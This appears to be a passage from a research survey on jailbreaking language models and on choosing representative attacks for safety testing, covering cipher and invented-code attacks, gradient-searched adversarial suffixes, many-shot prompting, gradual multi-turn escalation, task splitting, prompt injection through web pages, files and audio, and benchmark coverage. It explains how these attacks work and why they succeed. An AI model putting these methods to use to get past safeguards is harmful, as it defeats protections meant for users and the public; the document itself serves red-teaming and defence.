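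People still use encodings to attack current models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) groups ciphers, unusual character sets and foreign languages as obfuscation. This group obtained harmful answers from all seven models tested, including four that gave none to direct requests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) lists 28 jailbreaks, of which at least seven use an encoding. Five of those seven came from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, so people are evidently still inventing new attacks of this kind.

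### Codes taught in the prompt

An attacker can use a prompt to teach a model a code it didn't already know. In Huang, Li and Tang's bijection learning attack, the prompt explains a randomly generated code, and both the request and the answer are written in it. The code is a bijection, or one-to-one correspondence, so the attacker can turn the answer back into English. Because the code is new each time, the developer can't have included it in safety training, and the number of possible codes is practically endless.

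The attack succeeded on 86.3% of the 320 HarmBench requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 82.1% with Claude 3 Haiku, 78.1% with Claude 3 Opus, 64.1% with GPT-4o mini and 59.1% with GPT-4o. The attacker could try 20 codes per request on the Claude models and 36 or 40 on the GPT models. On all five models, the attack's success rate was at least 30 percentage points higher than that of the 11 published encodings combined.

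Huang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the codes. The smaller models understood and refused requests in the easiest codes, but wrote gibberish when given the hardest. The attack worked best with codes of intermediate difficulty, and harder codes worked better against stronger models.

The researchers explain this as computational overload. The model has to translate the request, work out an answer and judge whether the request is forbidden, all at once, and translation leaves too little capacity for the judgement. To support this, they gave the models an ordinary multiple-choice exam written in the codes, and scores fell steadily as the codes became harder. They present overload as an alternative to mismatched generalisation, but the experiment doesn't really distinguish the two explanations, because harder codes are also less familiar.

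### Does capability widen the range?

The bijection paper claims that more capable models are more severely affected. This extends the idea of mismatched generalisation to invented codes, since codes that current models can't learn may work on their successors.

There is good evidence that stronger models can read more codes, since weaker models failed at codes that stronger ones learned. The evidence that attacks then succeed more often is mixed, even within the paper. The attack success rate was lower for GPT-4o than for the smaller GPT-4o mini, despite a few more tries, and lower for Claude 3 Opus than for Claude 3 Haiku. The claim of greater severity rests on a smaller comparison, with 35 requests and six tries each, in which the strongest model of a family had the highest peak success rate. That model also kept more of its ability on the multiple-choice exam while using the code, so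 its forbidden answers were likely to be more competent. The quality an answer loses through the jailbreak itself is called the jailbreak tax, and it could be lower for stronger models even if attacks on them succeeded less often.

An attacker needs a form that the model can read but in which it does not reliably refuse harmful requests. More capable models can read more forms, but they may also refuse reliably in more of them, since a model that can decode a request might be expected to recognise what it has decoded. The bijection experiments show only that refusal lagged behind reading ability in 2024.

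Claude Sonnet 4 is the best example of S catching up. When Atil and colleagues sent it harmful requests as logic formulas, it usually explained why the action was dangerous, and sometimes explained how to read the formula instead. Its rate stayed at 6%, the same as in English, while GPT-4o's rose from 4% to 61%. Both models could read the notation, so they must have differed in what they did after reading it. Sonnet 4 was less reliable in other languages, reaching 19% in Spanish and 29.5% in Swahili. The researchers had no native speaker to check the Swahili scores.

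Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) ran five trials per model and found that some newer models gave harmful answers in ciphers that older and smaller models answered with gibberish. Rivasseau also reports that models that reasoned before answering translated the request back into English and kept to their safety training, but gives no figures for them. This observation is plausible under either explanation of why codes work, because a model that has written the request out in English faces the kind of text its safety training covered and has finished translating before it has to decide whether to comply.

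A filter separate from the model may not get this benefit. Huang and colleagues found that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a filter for itself, lowered their attack's success rate by only about 10 points.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* concludes that a model's size does not reliably predict its robustness, based on a correlation of −0.64 between size and overall attack success rate. That correlation means larger models tended to resist attacks better, but with only seven models it could easily be due to chance.

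A more capable model can read a wider range of inputs. Whether a wider range of attacks also succeeds depends on the model's training and on whether it works out what an input means before it commits to an answer. An operator who switches to a stronger model should retest the encodings that produced nonsense on the old one, because those results didn't show that the old model would have refused had it understood the request.

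### Strings found by automated search

The last kind of attack in this group leaves the request in plain words and adds a string that usually looks like gibberish. A program finds the string by searching for whatever makes the model least likely to refuse. The model doesn't have to decode the request, and a filter that checks only the request can still recognise it, but the added string changes how the model responds.

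Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG. It automates an attack that Wei and colleagues had tried by hand, in which the model begins its answer by agreeing. The search looks for a suffix s, a string placed after the request, that minimises

loss(s) = −log P(agreeing opening | request followed by s).

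A lower loss means the model is more likely to begin by agreeing. The search can't try every suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, for example, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes, and 640,000 options for changing even a single token. The program therefore uses the gradient, which is calculated from the model's internal weights, to estimate which changes would lower the loss most. It tests a sample of these, keeps the best and repeats. To find a suffix that works across many requests and several models, it adds up their losses.

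The calculation requires access to the weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Zou and colleagues searched on open models and then tried the resulting suffixes on other models. On Vicuna, an open model, the attack succeeded for 99 of 100 harmful requests. On other models, the suffixes reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models.

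Later work has found transfer much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found that suffixes transferred inconsistently. Models trained on comparisons between answers were extremely hard to break, even when the search was run directly on them. In the bijection paper's tests, transferred suffixes succeeded on at most 13.1% of HarmBench requests for any of the five commercial models, and on 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer search method in *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low.

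Suffixes still transfer between closely related models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes placed in injected instructions rather than in users' requests. Suffixes found on the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, 21.7% on a much larger Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers, and 1.9% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Suffixes built to work across many tasks did somewhat better, at 7.7% on Gemini.

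*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines why some suffixes transfer. The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and measured how far each one moved the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with refusal. The suffixes that moved it furthest tended to work on other requests too, and requests that had activated this direction only weakly were the easiest to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between two requests mattered little. A suffix that works on a question about fraud may therefore work just as well on one about weapons, so an assessor who tests one subject learns little about which others are safe.

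Researchers disagree about whether larger models resist these searches better. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the success rate fell from 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters to 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on one with 20 billion. But the three models came from different developers, and the researchers kept the searches short to save computing time, which may have favoured the largest model. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that larger models did worse against gradient-based attacks. This was less true of GPT models, which the researchers attribute to stronger safety training.

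Tan and colleagues also found that, on their largest model, attacks succeeded more often for requests for harmful code (12.3%) than for standard harmful requests (4.0%). They suspect that models are worse at detecting bad intent in programming tasks.

Old suffixes copied from elsewhere are now a minor threat to a deployed model with private weights and no close open relative. An operator who runs an open model, or a lightly modified version of one, faces a greater threat because an attacker can download the open weights and use them to search for new suffixes. The search methods are also improving. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with access to model weights devised methods that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones. A test that uses only published suffixes will underestimate what an attacker with the weights can do.

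## Spreading out: long prompts, dialogue, documents and images

An attack can be a prompt as long as a book, a conversation in which every message looks ordinary, or a set of harmless questions whose answers the attacker plans to combine. It can also arrive in a web page or a recording that somebody else made. A filter that checks one message at a time misses many of these attacks, because the forbidden purpose is visible only when the pieces are read together.

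### Many-shot prompting

Language models learn from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A user who wants letters sorted by subject can show the model a few sorted letters, and it will usually continue the pattern without further training. Attackers exploit this in many-shot prompting by writing a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another, then putting the real request at the end.

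Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that whether this works depends largely on the number of examples. With Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The attack was new because prompts had only just become long enough: during 2023, the longest prompt a model could take grew from about 4,000 tokens (a long essay) to 10 million (several novels). In the researchers' tests of malicious requests, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

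The effect of adding examples follows a power law:

−E[log P(forbidden answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a forbidden answer, averaged over many requests. A smaller value means the answer is more likely. C sets the starting point, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor that the value can't go below, however many examples there are.

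With the invented values C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example gives 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Sixteen examples give 2.5, or 8%, and 256 give 0.625, or 54%. A developer who fits this curve to short prompts can predict how often long ones will succeed, even when successes with the short prompts are too rare to count.

The formula also distinguishes defences that stop the attack from those that only make it longer. If training doubled C to 20 in the invented case, the attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 54%. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training and training on many-shot attacks both raised C without lowering α. They thought this might be enough for a product that limits prompt length, though combining the examples with another jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed. A warning placed before and after the prompt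 worked better, cutting the attack's success rate on one set of requests from 61% to 2%, but the researchers did not measure how much worse it would make the model for ordinary users.

Two findings make the attack harder to contain. Examples on other subjects worked too if they were varied, so an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the forbidden subject. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples, as their higher α shows. In-context learning on harmless tasks follows the same kind of law as the attack, so a developer who suppressed in-context learning altogether would probably damage a useful ability.

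*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again on Llama 3.1 8B. These models are old or small, and the constants for current ones may be very different. Exposure also depends on the product, because the basic attack needs a programming interface. ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history, so an assessor who tests only the chat website could miss the attack.

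### Gradual escalation

In a gradual attack, the user starts with a harmless question on a broad subject and moves toward a forbidden subject over several messages, each building on what the model has just written. The user's messages can avoid alarming words because the model's answers supply them. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) calls this method Crescendo and compares it to the foot-in-the-door technique of starting with a small request, which resembles commitment in the Wharton persuasion experiments.

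To test how much earlier turns matter, the researchers used a three-message conversation that got Llama 2 70B to fulfill a mild request, writing a paragraph containing a swear word. With both earlier messages in place, the estimated chance that the model would agree to the last one was 99.9%. Without the first message, it was 17.3%. When the last message named the swear word instead of referring back to the model's answer, the chance fell below 1%, even with both earlier messages in place. This is one request on one model, and the researchers inferred agreement from the likely first word of the reply. But the differences are very large, so a tester can't judge a message without the conversation around it.

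The researchers then used GPT-4 to run the attack automatically, with up to ten turns. Whenever the target refused, the program deleted that exchange from the conversation and tried another question. On 50 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the average success rate was 56.2% with GPT-4 as the target and 82.6% with Google's Gemini Pro. At least one of ten runs succeeded for 98% of the requests on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro. Many-shot prompting averaged 37.0% on GPT-4 in the same comparison. These rates are approximate because GPT-4 also judged the answers, and people checked only the highest-scoring ones.

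A defence that works against single prompts may fail against attacks spread over a dialogue. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal activity. An automated judge scored 54.2% of the Crescendo attacks on it as successful. Because the judge was sometimes wrong, the researchers carried out five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked. *MultiBreak* (2026), which presents a collection of multi-turn attacks, found that prompts that seem benign alone can become effective attacks inside a dialogue.

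### Human attackers

People are good at attacking models over several turns of conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defences, each built on Llama 3 8B, with 240 HarmBench requests. Each tester used an ordinary chat window and had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester failed to get a complete answer, or a reviewer rejected it, another could start over. Reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the successes.

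Against the three defences with public weights, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, Cygnet, they succeeded 70.4% of the time. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, though under different conditions. The testers needed more than one turn for 91.6% of their successes. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

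The comparison does not show whether the testers did better because they were human or because they used dialogue, since all six automated attacks used a single turn. Li and colleagues warn against reading it as a contest between humans and machines, and add that human testing costs orders of magnitude more. Still, the testers broke Cygnet more often than another defence that had looked weaker against automated attacks, so an operator who chose between the two on automated scores alone would have picked the one that people found easier to break.

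### Why dialogue adds more than extra words

Longer prompts also give an attacker more choices, but the attacker has to make all of them before seeing a result. In a dialogue, every reply carries information, such as which part of a request the model objects to, and the next message can depend on it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's reply at turn t as

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t−1)),

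where q_t is the attacker's message and H_(t−1) is the conversation before it. An adaptive attacker likewise chooses q_t after reading H_(t−1).

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the attacker has three possible messages at each turn and that the model either refuses or answers. Three turns then give this tree of decisions:

```
Turn 1: choose 1 of 3 messages
├── refusal → Turn 2: choose 1 of 3
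│   ├── refusal → Turn 3: choose 1 of 3
│   └── answer  → Turn 3: choose 1 of 3
└── answer  → Turn 2: choose 1 of 3
    ├── refusal → Turn 3: choose 1 of 3
    └── answer  → Turn 3: choose 1 of 3
```

With three possible messages and two possible replies, each turn can go 3 × 2 = 6 ways, so three turns give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible conversations. An attacker who fixes all three messages in advance has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible scripts. An attacker who adapts to the replies must choose a message for each of the seven decision points in the conversation tree, which gives 3^7 = 2,187 possible plans. A fourth turn raises these totals to 1,296 conversations, 81 scripts and more than 14 million plans.

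The attacker can also use the replies to see which step failed and retry only that step. Imagine an attack that needs three answers in a row, where each message has an independent 50% chance of getting one. A fixed script of three messages works 12.5% of the time. With nine messages, the attacker could run three such scripts, and at least one would succeed 33% of the time. If the attacker can instead take back a refused message and try another, up to three times per step, each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole attack succeeds 67% of the time, twice as often with the same nine-message limit. The automated Crescendo attack uses this method when it deletes a refused question, though real messages are not independent and the gain will vary.

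Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that adapting to the model's replies helps attacks in practice. They ran five published dialogue attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, allowed each at most ten exchanges with the model, and counted a success only when three judge models agreed. The two attacks in which each message is based on the model's last reply, Crescendo and XTeaming, did best. On GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded for 67.3% of the requests and XTeaming for 59.8%, while the three attacks with messages planned in advance succeeded for between 17.6% and 44.7%. All the rates were lower on GPT-5, where XTeaming had the highest at 25.2%.

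The planned attacks can still revise a message after a refusal, so they are not quite fixed scripts. The attacks also differ in other ways, and the researchers suggest adaptation only as a possible explanation. Their results show that a published success rate for a dialogue attack means little by itself. One of the planned attacks had scored 86.8% on GPT-4o with its original judge and a generous budget, but requiring all three judges to agree cut that to 17.6%.

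A tester may not need a long list of strategies. When Zhang and colleagues repeated Crescendo's single strategy with some randomness in the wording, it eventually did about as well as XTeaming, which used a different strategy for each run. Many different conversations evidently lead to the same weaknesses.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The broadest recent comparison of single messages with dialogue comes from the network equipment company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Depending on the model, single-turn attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time and multi-turn attacks 7.9% to 88.3%. The table shows results for seven of the models.

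| Model | Single turn | Multiple turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models ranked quite differently on dialogue than on single prompts. GPT-5.4 was within about half a percentage point of the best model on single prompts, but nine of the 15 models resisted dialogue better. A third of the single prompts succeeded against Nova 2 Lite, yet it had the lowest multi-turn rate of all. The two Grok rows describe one model with a setting switched on or off. The setting halved its multi-turn rate, so an operator could change the model's exposure to multi-turn attacks without changing its name on any document.

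The falling rates for Amazon's models need explaining. Extra turns can't make a capable attacker weaker, since someone who may send several messages can always stop after one. The most likely reason is that the two tests used different attacks, and the single-turn set happened to include more attacks that work on these models. If so, the increases for other models also partly reflect the different attacks, and GPT-5.4's ninefold increase can't be attributed to extra turns alone.

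The multi-turn success rate is a share of the 6,986 attacks, which took place in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation. The share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded is probably higher.

Averaged across the models, role-play was the most effective of five strategies, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation the least, at 20.0%. But within every strategy, the most and least exposed models were at least 79 percentage points apart. A tester therefore learns more from trying several strategies on the model being tested than from knowing which strategy works best on average.

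Cisco sells AI security products. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn attacks* (2026), the findings will inform one of them, AI Defense, and the researchers argue that protection has to move outside the model. Cisco would benefit if customers agreed. Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly for their difficulty and tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed on deployed products. The change in ranking is more useful to an assessor. Li and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of defences changed when humans tested them.

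### Splitting a task into harmless parts

An attacker can go further and spread the attack over several conversations, so that no single one contains it. They divide a harmful task into parts that look innocent, get each part from the model separately and combine the results. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that this requires no jailbreak, because the model has no reason to refuse any of the questions. Better refusal training would not help much unless it also made the model refuse many innocent people.

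The parts can also go to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who give the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model that refuses malicious requests, and the easy but malicious part to a weak model that doesn't. The paper tests this by trying to generate insecure code and explicit images. Testing each model separately would not reveal the problem, because the strong model does only permitted work and the weak one could not have done the difficult part.

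*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect on agents, which are models that use tools such as databases and file stores to carry out tasks. Its 253 tasks are set in a simulated company and include financial crime, data theft and tampering with audit records. A program split each task into six parts on average. The researchers cleared the conversation after every part to imitate an attacker who uses several accounts. Only the changed files and records connected one part to the next.

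Six of the seven agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks, but refused any part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Splitting the tasks raised the share they completed from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh, a small open coding model, refused few tasks in either form. When a split attack failed, the agent had usually made a mistake with the tools. Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer than GPT-5 mini. The researchers attributed this to overthinking rather than caution.

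As a check, they gave the whole tasks to a small model with its refusals removed. It refused none of the tasks but completed none either. An attacker therefore gains by splitting a task for a capable model instead of giving it whole to an unrestricted weak one.

The researchers designed these tasks to be divisible, so we can't tell from the results how many harmful projects would divide as neatly. It is also debatable whether the parts are harmless, since some look that way only because the damaging details are in a file instead of the instruction. Still, three separate safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts harmless when given them one at a time. Companies' records of misuse include cases of attackers splitting tasks, and an assessor who scores each prompt separately will miss this.

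### Material from people the operator does not know

So far the attacker has been the user. When a prompt includes web pages, files or other outside material, people who have no account with the operator and have agreed to no rules can also attack the model. The operator can't warn or ban them as it could a user.

| Entrance | Who may have shaped the material | What makes it hard to check |
|---|---|---|
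| Retrieved web page | Anyone who can edit the page or comment on it | It can change after the operator has approved the site |
| File | Its writer and everyone who has edited it | It can contain text that the user never sees |
| Tool result | The service's owner, or strangers whose text the service passes on, such as senders of email | It arrives in the middle of a legitimate task |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose material the model read in an earlier session | An instruction may take effect long after it came in |
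| Image | Whoever made or altered it | A text filter cannot read words in a picture |
| Speech | Whoever made the recording or is near the microphone | Small changes in sound can escape a listener |

The number of possible authors can grow quickly. A model that sorts an inbox with messages from 80 senders reads text from 80 outside authors, in addition to the operator and the user. Any of them could attempt a prompt injection and could use the methods from earlier sections, such as another language or an unusual style. In a case from August 2026, web pages contained encrypted instructions.

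Outside authors write their text once and often never see how the model responds, so they usually can't try different follow-ups to its replies as users can. They can make up for this by practising on their own copy of the same product. An agent that answers emails or posts comments may also let them see its replies.

OpenAI's ranking of messages by source, which puts outside material last, may not hold once a task is under way. The training of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b includes such a ranking. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, from the company Aladdin Security, reports that the model was vulnerable in 98.8% of tests that inserted harmful tool calls into a legitimate task. The figure deserves little weight, because the paper doesn't give the number of scenarios and says little about them. The researchers think that once a task has begun innocently, the model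 continues to treat later steps as innocent, which resembles the explanation for gradual escalation.

Images and sound add another difficulty because an attacker can alter them in much finer steps than text, changing a pixel or a sound wave by an amount too small to notice. Long before chatbots, as Li and colleagues recall, researchers had shown that nearly invisible changes to a picture can make an image classifier give a very different output.

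Speech models have the same weakness. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) asked two open speech models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, 246 harmful questions in synthetic voices. Neither model complied with any question in clean speech, and adding random noise made no difference. The researchers then computed a faint noise for each recording to push the model towards an agreeing answer, and success rose to 79.5% and 91.7%. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the intended agreeing response, so these rates may overstate how much usable harmful content the models produced.

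This is the audio counterpart of optimised strings, and it also requires access to the model's weights. The study doesn't show whether such recordings transfer to speech models whose weights are private. An operator who runs an open speech model is already exposed. Both models would have scored perfectly on a test with clean recordings.

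## Choosing attacks that represent the whole range

An assessor has to choose perhaps a few dozen attacks and use them to predict how the model will respond to all the others. Pollsters do something similar when they question a thousand voters, but they know roughly who the voters are. Nobody has a complete list of attacks, and attackers keep inventing more.

To build a test set, the assessor sorts the known attacks by how they work, picks some from every group, combines some of them, and holds some back from the people who train or tune the defences. Sorting is useful only if attacks in the same group tend to succeed and fail together. How far this is true is an open question, and some researchers argue that nearly all jailbreaks reuse the same few hundred tricks.

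### Sorting by mechanism

Counting attacks by name is unreliable. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, reviewed 932 papers and found 29 different names for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the string search that Zou and colleagues introduced. AutoDAN, another automated attack, went by 11 names. Someone who samples from a list of names could test the same attack several times and mistake the repeats for variety.

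Almost any attack method can be used with almost any request, so sorting attacks by subject doesn't help in choosing a representative set. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, therefore uses two separate sets of categories in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), one for the harm an answer could do and one for the mechanism used to get the answer.

But "mechanism" can mean several things. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into seven types, including searches guided by the model's internal probabilities, prompts written by another model, strategies designed by people, and conversations of several turns. The first three account for 23 of the 34 attacks in its overview. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives each attack two labels, one for how it searches for a working prompt and one for how it packages the request. Two labels describe attacks better, because an automated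 search can produce either a persuasive essay or a string of gibberish, and a defence against one may have no effect on the other.

People assessing defences can also sort attacks by the safeguard each attack gets past. If the same improvement would stop two attacks, they are nearly duplicates for this purpose, however different they look. Iyer and colleagues used this principle to check what the public test sets cover.

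### An audit of public test sets

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks took their papers from a public database covering early 2023 to the first half of 2026. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack the papers mentioned, which gave 6,366 mentions. Merging duplicates left 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, and the researchers built a taxonomy of 507 categories. The papers supplied at least one attack for 401 of the categories. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about possible threats.

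They then placed the categories in a grid of 24 cells, arranged by the attacker's aim and the safeguard that the attack gets past. The aims are based on a standard checklist of security threats. For example, a prompt that gets a model to write malware counts as a forbidden answer, which a filter on the model's answers might stop. A prompt that gets an agent to run malware counts as a hijacked tool, which calls for limits on what the agent can do.

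The table shows how many categories each cell contains and which of the three main benchmarks test it. H is HarmBench, which has its own set of attacks. Its test requests also appear in several of the studies above. InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test prompt injection against agents.

| What the attack gets past | Forbidden answers | Hijacked tools | Leaked information | Disrupted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
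| The ranking of instructions | 78 (H, partly) | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety training, through persuasion or deception | 108 (H) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Input filters, through disguised text | 125 (H) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguards that cover only text | 53 (H, partly) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The boundary between users and outside material | 0 | 45 (I, A) | 0 (I, A) | 4 |
| Protections on the model's internal workings | 13 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

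HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or four without the two that HarmBench covers only partly. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT added no new cells. The researchers also say that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but their mapping puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, and only HarmBench shares none with the others.

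The 25% figure is a share of cells, so it does not mean that benchmarks miss three quarters of all jailbreaks. Nine of the uncovered cells involve disrupting the service, for instance by running up huge costs, or interfering with the model's internal workings. Neither is a way of asking for a forbidden answer, and excluding them raises coverage to six of 15 cells. Those six cells also contain about 80% of the categories. Iyer and colleagues object to counting by category because it measures what researchers have studied, which may differ from what is dangerous.

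Coverage looks worse within the cells, and an assessor who only ticked off cells would miss the gaps. HarmBench has 18 attack methods for the 364 categories in the four cells it covers. It gets full credit for disguised text, but its methods there all search for adversarial strings or prompts, and none uses a cipher or a low-resource language. The taxonomy groups gradual conversations with role-play under deception. HarmBench gets full credit for that cell too, although its listed methods include no gradual conversation.

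The grid has other weak points. It has no categories for attacks that use outside material to leak information, although two benchmarks test such attacks. When two experts independently classified the same 115 attacks, they agreed on the category for 70% of them and on the cell for 86%. The database is also incomplete. Another survey cited 26 papers that belonged in the database, but it contained only eight of them, though the taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18.

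### How fast the list grows

The same data give a rough idea of how quickly a test set goes out of date. Iyer and colleagues counted a mention of an attack as novel if the paper presented the attack as its own contribution. Overall, 18.4% of mentions were novel. The share fell from 26.9% in the second half of 2023 to 14.7% in the second half of 2024, then rose to 20.4% in the first half of 2026. Between the last two periods, the number of novel mentions grew much more than the share did, from 142 to 357, because researchers were publishing more papers.

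The 18% can't support the researchers' conclusion that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. Its denominator includes every old attack that a paper cites, so longer literature reviews would lower the percentage. Also, 1,133 groups of attacks kept their novel status after checks, but only 401 categories contain any attacks, so most novel attacks must share a category with others.

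The count could be too high, because the researchers may have missed false claims of novelty that no other paper contradicted. It could also be too low, because Gemini found only 76 of 85 attacks in a sample that an expert checked by hand, and the nine it missed were all lesser-known. The data support the conclusion that researchers are still publishing new attacks at least as fast as before. They don't show how many of those attacks would work on a model that resists the old ones.

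### Drawing the sample

A random sample would mostly reflect what interests researchers. Three quarters of the 507 categories are meant to elicit forbidden answers, and only 49 use outside material. A random draw of 20 categories would miss all 49 about one time in eight. That would be a serious omission when testing a model that reads email. The assessor can avoid it by setting a minimum for each group, then adding attacks where the product is most exposed.

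*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* takes most of its 28 jailbreaks from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, including bug bounty participants and government testers in Britain and the United States. The rest come from academic papers. This probably makes the set more realistic than one drawn from papers alone. However, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, so an average over all of them would mainly measure resistance to ciphers. An assessor with a set like this should report results for each type of attack separately.

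The sample also needs attacks that combine techniques, because attackers use them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gave more than one label to most of the jailbreak conversations it labelled. Role-play was the most common technique in the combined attacks, occurring 331 times.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a primitive as a single technique, a composite as an arrangement of two or more primitives, and a variant as a composite with every detail fixed, down to the file format. Testers run variants, but ten variants of one composite may add less information than one new primitive. FAR.AI calls its list a representative working set and does not claim it is complete. The list currently leaves out dynamic attacks, which are often more complex and expensive to run.

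The choice of attacks also depends on what the assessor is testing. *BELLS-O* (2026) excludes prompts found by automated search because they are tied to the model used to find them. That makes sense for comparing filters, as the paper does, but someone assessing an open model should include these prompts, since attackers can run the search on the same weights.

Two closely related models can need different samples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares how vulnerable pairs of models are to each prompt. For models trained with the same recipe, vulnerability correlated at 0.85 on 2,000 prompts from the public WildJailbreak dataset. When the researchers kept the training run the same but changed the safety examples used in fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.39. On 1,212 jailbreaks written by people, the correlation stayed at about 0.8. The test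 used only one main recipe and one alternative set of safety data, but it suggests that a developer who changes the safety data should reselect some of the test prompts.

Results from other models can give an assessor some idea of which attacks will work on the model being tested. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 requests on 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They rated two models as more similar the more often both treated the same harmless prompts as close to one another. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak that was strong on one was likely to work on the other. Results for less similar pairs varied, so a jailbreak's failure on one model is a weak reason to leave it out of tests on another.

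### Holding attacks back

Developers can train a model on public attacks, and it may then do well on them without becoming much safer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares filters on public benchmark prompts and on new ones. One filter's accuracy fell from 64.8% on the public prompts to 24.1% on the new ones, while the most consistent filter lost 6.5 points. The researchers suspect that some filters' training data included the benchmark prompts, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

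A held-out attack is one that nobody used to train or tune the defence. Holding out a few wordings of a familiar attack tests whether the defence memorised phrases. Testing whether the defence works against methods its developers had not considered requires holding out a whole attack family, meaning a group of attacks that share a mechanism. An assessor who wants to estimate exposure to future attacks should therefore hold out at least one family, and preferably several dissimilar ones.

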